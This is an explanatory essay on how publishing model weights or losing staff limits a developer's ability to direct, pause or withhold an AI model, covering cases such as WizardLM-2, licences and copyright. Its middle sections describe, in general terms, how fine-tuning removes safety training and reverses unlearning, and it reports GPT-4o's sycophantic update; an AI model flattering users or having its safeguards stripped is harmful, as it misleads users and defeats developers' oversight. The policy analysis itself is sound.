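# How open-weight release and staff departures limit a developer's control over an AI project

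## What it takes to direct, pause or withhold an AI project

The organisation that trains an AI model (here called the "developer", as distinct from the people it employs) normally decides what the model will be good at, who may use it and when work on it ends. The developer can lose some of that control if outsiders already have copies of the model, usually because the developer published it. It can also lose some if the researchers and engineers who built the model leave and take what they know to another employer or a company of their own.

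How much control a developer loses depends on what it wants to do and which parts of the project have moved elsewhere. If others have copies of a model, the developer can still direct its own next version, but it cannot make the existing model unavailable.

### Weights, hosted models and open weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the network predicts text well. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials whose settings hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone who wants to run the model needs only the weights and some code for applying them.

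Leading AI models take a long time to develop and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Staff first collect and clean the training data. Pre-training then gives the model its general knowledge, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, which takes less computing power but a great deal of labour. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with an interface and filters, and deploys it.

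With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a contractor runs. Users send requests through an app, or from their own software through a programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers adapt a model, but on the developer's machines. In each case, the developer can watch how people use the model, change it for everybody at once, or turn it off.

In everyday usage, open weights are weights that anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines them more strictly, requiring the release to include the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone who has these can run the model without asking the developer. They can also make a derivative model by training it further,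 merging it with another model or compressing it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). The company had a practical reason to give up control. According to Krywko, it had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the model's debut because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and releasing the weights allowed other firms to serve the model on their own machines.

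A model's weights are stored as a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but running a very large model is expensive. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each or 810 at two. Loading even the smaller version takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced these at about $200,000, excluding the servers around them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at roughly half a byte each, and iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* gives the download size as about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, although running the model takes data-centre hardware. Some smaller models, including compact relatives of DeepSeek's R1, can run on a personal computer.

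An open-weight release gives away less than an open-source one, though people often call both "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source software, has also written one for open-source AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, along with the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight releases leave out the data and much of the code. In the words of *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), open weights provide "only the finished artifact". Some releases also come with a use-restricted licence, which lets people copy the model but forbids certain uses or users.

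People disagree about what counts as open source AI. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objects that the Open Source Initiative's definition lets developers keep training data secret, because he considers the data to be a neural network's source code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) avoids the dispute by making "fully open source" a separate category for projects that publish the whole pipeline, including the data, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

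Releasing the weights affects a developer's control more than any of these finer grades. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), but they can adapt it extensively with the weights alone.

### Three powers over a project

Directing a project means deciding what it becomes, including what data the model is trained on, what behaviour post-training rewards, which safeguards the product has and what the next version is for. To do this, the developer needs people willing to do the work, computing power, and either the existing weights or the means to train new ones. It also needs users to adopt the result. Users of a hosted model get the new version automatically, but users with open weights can keep the old one for as long as they like, so the developer directs only the versions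 it makes itself.

Pausing a project means stopping further work on it, temporarily or permanently. A developer can pause its own work by cancelling training runs and reassigning staff, but the model's development stops altogether only if nobody else is able and willing to continue it. A pause can also cover only part of the work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish limits on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). They argue that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on new training matter less and the focus has to shift to inference.

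A developer may pause only part of a project. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

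Withholding a model means keeping others from using it, either by never releasing it or by taking away access. For this to work, no usable copy can exist outside the developer's control, and the developer must be able to shut users out of its servers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 shows why outside copies matter. As Perez recounts, the bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. The requirement would not have covered derivatives on other people's computers.

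Stopping even a hosted model may require several parties to act. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to act through other software, often runs on one firm's servers while the model runs on another's. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Perez found that, in their published commitments, OpenAI commits to halting development at its highest risk threshold, Google DeepMind to withholding deployment, and Anthropic to delaying both in certain circumstances, but none provides for halting a model already in operation.

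### What copies, what walks out and what stays

Chips are easier for a developer to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and that two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models lack both properties. Once they are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. They are also easy to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates the physical footprint of data and algorithms as small and that of computing power as relatively large.

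Computing power does not leave with released weights or departing staff, though the developer may not own it. Most developers rent it, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that market outside China. A developer can end its own rental, but it has no say over what the provider rents to other customers, who may want to run a copy of the same model.

Staff knowledge differs from the other inputs to an AI project. Some of it is recorded in documents and code, which can be copied. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and it goes with the person who has it. A developer still has its files after someone copies them, but it loses an engineer's tacit knowledge when the engineer leaves. That loss is hard to measure because, as Sastry and colleagues note, talent is harder to quantify than chips.

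| Asset | How it moves | Directing | Pausing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copy as a file | Any holder can train a copy in another direction | Outside work can continue from any copy | Fails once a usable copy is in other hands |
| Code | Copies as a file | Any holder can change it | Shortens the way for anyone who wants to resume | Of little use for running the model without the weights |
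| Training data and recipe | Copy where written down; staff carry the rest | Needed to rebuild the model from the start | Let others repeat the training | Let others build an equivalent model |
| Computing power | Stays put, owned or rented | Determines which training runs can happen | Developer can stop its own runs | Developer can close its own service, and no one else's |
| Staff knowledge | Walks out | Developer needs enough people to carry out its plans | Former staff can do similar work elsewhere | Helps a rival reach the same ability, without the model itself |
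| Name and licence | Stay with the developer | Mark which version is official | Let the developer close the official line | Can forbid uses, if the developer can enforce the terms |

No single input is enough to build a frontier model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for training as separate inputs, any of which can become a bottleneck. Whether one does depends on how well the others can substitute for it. If experience cannot replace experiments, a brilliant team without chips will make little progress. If AI agents learn to do every part of the research, a shortage of human researchers would hold a project back less, and a departure would hurt the old employer less and help the new one less. As long as agents can do only some parts, the people who can do the rest will remain scarce.

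### Copies, development and capability

A developer that says it has lost control of a model could mean three different things, and the remedies differ.

**Control of copies** is a developer's ability to decide who has an existing model's weights and who can run them, and to delete or change those weights. Publishing the weights ends this control because the developer cannot recall them.

**Control of development** is control over what the model becomes. A developer can share this control without losing it entirely. Others may start a fork, a separate line of development based on a copy, without anyone's consent, while the original developer continues to produce the version most people use. A developer can also lose much of this control even when every copy is secure, if too few people remain who know how to develop the model further.

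**Control of the capability** means control over whether anyone else obtains the same ability. It is the hardest to keep, because a rival needs neither the weights nor the staff. The rival can work out the methods independently or use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method can spread abilities even from models whose weights are private. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so restricting access to the teacher doesn't affect a student that has already been trained.

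### An invented case: stopping model M

Suppose a laboratory of sixty people has trained a model, M, with about 400 billion weights. After a worrying test result, the laboratory decides that nobody should train M further or use it.

*M is hosted only, and the team stays.* The laboratory closes the app and the API, cancels the training runs and secures the weights. Customers lose access to M at once, and nobody can develop it further. M's past output survives, including code that now runs in other companies' products and orders already placed by an agent built on M. A competitor that saved enough of M's answers can still train a student model on them, and competitors that never used M carry on as before. The laboratory has kept control of the copies and of development, but its control of the capability was only ever a lead over competitors.

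*The laboratory published M's weights six months ago.* It can still take the same steps, but they end only its own service and work on M. It can also ask the sites that distribute the weights to take them down, which would deter casual users, but a determined user could find a copy elsewhere. Anyone with the weights can keep running M if they own or rent enough chips, perhaps eight for a model of this size, or fewer for a compressed derivative. Outsiders do not get the laboratory's fixes, its next version or any data it never released. Whether M's development slows depends on who else has the people and chips to continue it and wants to.

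Suppose M's weights are still secret, but thirty of the sixty people who worked on M now work for a rival. The laboratory can still stop M as completely as if everyone had stayed, provided that nobody took a copy of the weights. But the rival's new staff remember which data helped, which experiments failed and how the last stages of training went. If the rival must start from nothing, it needs its own data and chips, and weeks or months for pre-training alone. If it already has a strong base model, the new staff may only need to improve the post-training, and M's abilities could reappear much sooner. The laboratory may also find M harder to restart than to stop, because it would have the weights but only half the people who knew what to do with them.

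## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

A developer that hosts its model can read a request, block the answer, refuse a customer or swap in a different model, because every request passes through its servers. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy, because requests to that copy go to the holder's machine.

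A developer that publishes a model's weights and also hosts the model can still filter answers or close accounts on its own service, but a customer who objects can use the same model elsewhere.

### Withdrawing or repairing a model

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that by Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

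OpenAI's checks before launch had missed the fault. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The problem became clear only after the public had used the update for two days, when OpenAI could still undo the release.

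*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. When the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The number of separate copies is probably smaller, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. The paper describes no fault in gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI wanted to undo. If OpenAI found one, it could delete its upload and publish a corrected version, but the old files would stay on other people's machines.

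Once weights are public, a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Some users won't learn of it, and those who have adapted the model to their own work may have to adapt the new weights again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that many applications often depend on a few open models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause many of them to fail in the same way. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework.

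A host may also have to withdraw a model against its will. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access returned on July 1.

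Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with new restrictions that addressed the government's security concerns. Anthropic could impose these restrictions on every user. If the weights had been public, the government could have ordered Anthropic to stop distributing them, but people abroad could have kept running their existing copies without the restrictions.

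### What became of WizardLM-2

Microsoft tried to take back published weights in April 2024. On April 15, its WizardLM research team announced three language models in *Introducing WizardLM-2*. The team put the models with 141 billion and 7 billion weights on Hugging Face and promised the one with 70 billion within days.

Microsoft deleted the models a few hours later. The team apologised on April 16, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. It had missed toxicity testing, a check for abusive and otherwise harmful output, because it said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee cited in a news report that Slashdot quoted.

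By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

A user called alpindale put a copy of the largest model back on Hugging Face on April 16, on a page titled *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. More than two years later, in July 2026, the page still showed 9,808 downloads for the previous month. It credits Microsoft's team as the developer and includes the original licence, which permitted copying. The smaller model is also back online.

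People could use the withdrawn model without their own hardware. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available under another name and had a testing firm, Vijil, test it for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, compared with 89.46 for the model it was built on, which came from the French company Mistral. Only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks, and OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good score. Still, there is no sign in the results that the copies made toxic output easier to obtain, since the Mistral model was already public and did worse. Another commercial host, Featherless, still listed WizardLM-2 in May 2026.

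The withdrawal may have reduced WizardLM-2's audience. The model gets fewer than 10,000 downloads a month, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b, but it is also much older, and nobody knows how popular it would have been if Microsoft had left it up. Microsoft kept full control only of the third model, which the team had not yet uploaded for others to copy.

### Watching users, refusing them and filtering

A developer that hosts its model can check who customers are before giving them access and monitor their requests for patterns of abuse. It receives no usage data from downloaded copies, so it can't tell who is running them or connect a harmful output to a user.

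Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect ways for a developer to learn about misuse. It can study abuse of similar hosted models and test the derivatives that people publish. It can also build in a watermark that identifies the model's output, or a fingerprint that links later versions to the original. However, a determined user can remove either, and the developer can't learn about private derivatives by studying published ones. With these methods, the developer may find that a kind of misuse exists, but is unlikely to find out how common it is.

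A developer that hosts its model can refuse a user by closing an account or declining to open one, though this is imperfect, as Anthropic found when it could not separate foreign customers from American ones. Once a developer publishes the weights, it has no accounts to close, and everyone gets the model at once, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with as much money, data and expertise as the developer. Tse and colleagues point out that these groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then run without special skill.

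A filter is a program that screens requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. When the filter runs on a host's servers, the user cannot switch it off. A developer can publish a filter with the model's weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Tse and colleagues think publishing one still has some value, because it helps well-meaning businesses prevent accidents and may deter unsophisticated abusers.

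Researchers have removed safeguards from hosted models too, through the interfaces that some hosts offer for adapting a model. But Toh and Jain argue that the host can detect such an attempt and revoke access to the altered model, which it could not do if the customer had the weights.

### Safeguards inside the weights

In post-training, developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a downloaded model keeps this behaviour because the weights encode it. But anyone who can train the weights further can weaken it. Toh and Jain review experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars or less. Further training on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. The results of a developer's safety tests therefore may not hold for a version that someone else has changed.

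Researchers have looked for safeguards that survive such changes. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail or take much more work. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as making removal require effort closer to that of full retraining than to that of a brief adjustment. A related technique, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge a model has already acquired.

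Neither has worked reliably so far. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which as few as ten examples defeated the leading methods, apparently because unlearning had hidden the knowledge without removing it. They also warn that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is, since a defence that withstands the attacks its designers tried may fail against others. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them burdensome.

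If developers filter dangerous material out of the training data before pre-training, the model never learns it. An attacker then has no hidden knowledge to recover, and would have to find the material and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and compared the resulting models with models given defences only after training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering was ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining. According to Tse and colleagues, it did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

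OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse to estimate how dangerous an adversary could make it. The altered versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability, which OpenAI treated as reassuring. But Casper and colleagues report that data filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. If so, the altered versions stayed below the threshold mainly because the model's abilities were limited, and a more capable model with the same kind of filter might exceed it.

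There are several possible reasons for the conflict:

- **How much the developers removed.** Casper and colleagues think that filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It does much less against narrow scientific topics, or against simple tendencies such as producing offensive text.
- **What the model could look up.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while it is running, for example through a search tool. A filter could therefore look strong in a test without search and weak in a test with it.
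- **What the researchers measured.** *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with other defences, whereas OpenAI wanted to know whether its model could cross a fixed threshold. A filter could beat every alternative and still make little difference to the second question.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these matters most, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

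The support for filtering is also less independent than it looks. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and the review that discusses it, belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*, and commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues. Other groups, including researchers at Anthropic, have reported similar benefits, so the finding doesn't rest on his work alone. On present evidence, filtering seems the most promising of these defences, at least for knowledge that a developer can do without. It is much harder to apply to hacking, because attacking and defending computer systems require many of the same skills.

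Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published version. So far they have done this only with small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with the developer's authorisation, but nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model.

### What the developer can still influence

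A developer can ask hosting sites to remove copies, and removal deters casual users, but each site has to agree. Microsoft deleted its upload of WizardLM-2 from Hugging Face, but the site has continued to host a copy uploaded by someone else.

The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are so big that running them takes data-centre hardware, and altering them also takes expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. The developer doesn't control this barrier, which is lower than the price of the hardware suggests because commercial hosts spread the cost over many customers. Those hosts can choose to monitor and filter their own services, so they hold some of the powers the developer has lost.

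Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that legal responsibility should follow this division of power. He would hold developers responsible for testing and release decisions, and distributors for recording where a model came from and checking that its files are intact. Businesses that build products on a model would be responsible for what data and tools it can reach, and for which of its actions need a person's approval. This makes sense where such a business exists, but if someone runs a model alone on a private machine, the user is the only person left to regulate.

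Once weights are public, the strongest control a developer still has is over what it has not yet published. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Meta used this control. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's best hosted models, and launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model two days later. Meta, which had long championed open models, delayed releasing its largest, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might not publish its most advanced future models.

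A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and it could have stopped the release at any point before then.

Tse and colleagues propose a general procedure that sorts models into three zones by risk. If the risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone has tampered with the model, the developer publishes the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access. If the model crosses a "red line", such as serious help with a biological attack, the developer suspends the release. Because a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights, Tse and colleagues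 recommend judging a model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do, and setting the limits lower than for a hosted model.

Under the framework, developers weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which it might run and society's capacity to cope, then reach an overall judgement rather than apply a formula. Two companies could follow this procedure honestly and disagree about the same model. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, its only options under the framework are monitoring and whatever help hosting sites and other businesses are willing to give.

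### A hazard or a protection

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that publication is irreversible. People disagree about whether that is mainly a danger or mainly a benefit.

Toh and Jain think the danger of releasing a model's weights grows with its abilities. They would let anyone download models designed for teaching, because even a badly altered version could do only limited harm. For the most capable models, they want public bodies to decide who gets access, with every user identified and every use recorded. They also worry about derivative models, which may lack the original's safeguards and which nobody has to test before use. Altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and the original developers can no longer disable them.

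More than 230 companies and organisations make the opposite case in an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter is dated July 24, and Microsoft posted it in August with an extended list of signatories, which includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they value open weights because customers can adapt a model, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one provider. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

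The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates the worry about relying on hosted models. Customers lost both models for 19 days because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, including American customers, whom the order did not target. A business with its own copy of an open model would have carried on working. But for someone who thinks the government had good reason to act, the episode is an argument for hosting, because a dangerous model could be switched off in a day.

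Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and cloud companies and smaller hosts rent out the machines. That may explain why so many competing firms signed the same letter, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Hosted-model companies have their own interest in keeping customers dependent on them.

The signatories also claim that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix flaws, as with open-source software. The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Site owners have a reason to install a fix from Drupal's security team because the flaw puts their own sites at risk, but someone who wants a model without safeguards won't gain anything from a version that restores them. Open release can help defenders in other ways, such as by letting them study an attack with tools as capable as the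 attacker's. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers probably varies by field, and it depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn.

The two camps are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point, but he expected one to eventually. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied wanting to ban open-weight models. According to Buytaert, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

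People still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is thin. AI Frontiers puts it on those who want restrictions, and compares AI with electricity and the web, which nobody would ration because of an unproven risk. It also warns that if open models always lag behind, everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a few firms. Those who favor caution point out that a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases can each increase risk by a small, apparently acceptable amount and together increase it by a large one.

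Waiting to publish a model's weights is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the benefit that users lose in the meantime. That depends on whether the developer will learn anything by waiting. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that it often will, since two days of public use exposed a fault that internal testing had missed and could easily have missed again if it had run for weeks longer. Hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights would catch such faults. It would reveal much less about what people could do by altering the model, because they can't alter it freely until they have the weights. The developer has to try those alterations itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and accept that outsiders may eventually do better.

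## What a model licence can enforce after release

A developer that has published a model's weights has no technical way to stop people from running them, but it can still use a licence to set legal terms on who may use them, for what purposes and under what conditions. If someone breaks those terms, the developer can demand that they stop and, in principle, sue.

### How a licence works on weights

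Software licences rest on copyright, which bars everyone except the owner from copying or adapting a work without permission. A licence gives that permission to people who meet its conditions, so someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that the owner of open-source code could enforce a licence in this way. AI developers have applied the same arrangement to model weights.

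The most generous licences are called permissive. The MIT licence lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the work (quoted from AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*), as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 is similar, but it also covers patents and requires people to mark the files they change. Neither licence limits what people may use the work for.

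OpenRAIL licences (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License) add a list of forbidden uses. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence of the early Stable Diffusion image models, gives users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, subject to its terms. Users must not harass people with the model, for example, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next person. The developer can't withdraw the licence just because it changes its mind, but irrevocability doesn't protect a user who breaks the terms.

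Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models and kept more power for itself. The table compares the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) with the other two types.

| Clause | Apache 2.0 or MIT | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights granted | Use, change, share and sell | Use, change and share | Use, change and share, under a "limited" and non-transferable licence |
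| Forbidden uses | None | A list in the licence | A separate use policy |
| Excluded users | None | None | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; for some models, people and companies based in the EU |
| Duties when sharing | Keep the licence text and notices | Also bind recipients to the use restrictions | Include the agreement and a notice, display "Built with Llama", start the names of derivative models with "Llama" |
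| How it ends | Apache: copyright licence irrevocable, patent licence ends if the user sues over patents. MIT: no clause | Copyright licence irrevocable, patent licence ends if the user sues over patents | Meta may end it for a breach; it ends automatically if the user sues Meta for infringement by Llama |
| Duty to delete | None | None | Yes, once the licence ends |

Meta has used the 700 million threshold since Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023). It applies to user numbers in the month before a version's release, so a company that reaches 700 million users later doesn't need Meta's permission for that version. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that also handle images) from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though they may still use a finished product that contains one. According to The Decoder, Meta blamed this exclusion on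 "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), but older Gemma models remain under its *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026. Those terms forbid certain uses and require distributors to bind recipients to the same restrictions. If a user breaches the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it can block use remotely only on its own servers.

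Kimi K3, one of the leading Chinese models, has a licence aimed mainly at competing hosts. Moonshot AI requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue, from any source, over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

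Most open models have no such restrictions for the developer to enforce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, and only 21% referred to a use policy. In a wider survey of 1.7 million models, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, 2025) found licences on almost 650,000, of which 12.1% restricted what users could do.

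Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also has a separate usage policy, which neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because it grants broad rights of use and already lists every condition for passing the model on.

### New terms for the next version

Developers often change their terms between versions. Google loosened its terms with Gemma 4, while Moonshot tightened its terms with Kimi K3. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence, adding only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. The clause on hosting companies first appeared with K3 (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Meta barred users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from using the models to improve other language models. It revised this clause for Llama 3.1 (Mitchell 2024, *Llama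 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*), and the Llama 4 licence allows such use if the resulting model's name begins with "Llama".

A developer can set different licence terms for a new version because nobody yet has a copy or permission to use it. With an older version, people already have both. Under Apache 2.0 or OpenRAIL, the developer has promised that the permission is permanent. Meta made no such promise for Llama 4, but its licence lets it end the agreement only for a breach. The MIT licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable" or explain how the permission might end. A developer could try to withdraw it, but a business that had built a product on the model would argue that it had relied on the licence.

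A developer can loosen the terms of an old version much more easily than it can tighten them. Google could offer its older Gemma models under Apache 2.0, and no user would have a reason to object. But if it released a model under Apache 2.0 and later imposed restrictions, people could get a copy from someone else under the original licence. This is why the copy of WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face still carries the permissive terms under which Microsoft briefly published it. Software companies have met the same limit when relicensing established products.

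The provider of a hosted model can change the terms for existing customers. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) describes providers reserving the right to change any term unilaterally at any time. A customer who refuses the new terms can lose access.

Meta and Google might be able to change the Llama and Gemma licence terms after release, because each licence incorporates a use policy kept on a web page that the company can edit. But neither licence has users agree to future changes, and Google's terms define the agreement between the parties "as of the date of acceptance". Someone who accepted the policy in 2024 would have a good argument that the 2024 text still applies.

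### Does copyright cover weights at all?

Everything so far assumes that the developer owns something people need permission to copy. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that in the United States the developer probably doesn't.

Henderson and Lemley's first argument concerns authorship. The US Copyright Office protects a work only if a human exercised creative control over it and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It has refused to register images that people made by prompting an AI, comparing a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is at least as indirect. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an algorithm sets each of the billions of weights, and no engineer decides that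 a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2.

Copyright may also not cover weights because they are functional. The US Copyright Act does not protect procedures, processes, systems or methods of operation, however they are described. Weights turn an input into an output, which looks more like a method of operation than like a novel or a photograph.

An appeals court ruled in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983 that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Object code is just as functional as weights and almost as unreadable, so an obvious objection is that weights should be protected too. Henderson and Lemley reply that a program called a compiler produces object code by translating something a programmer wrote, so the human expression survives in another form, whereas weights have no human-written original.

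A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights embody that selection. US law protects a collection of facts or texts only if someone selected or arranged them creatively, and gathering everything available on the internet is not a creative choice. Even if careful filtering were creative enough, the developer would have to show that the model was substantially similar to the dataset, which would rarely be true.

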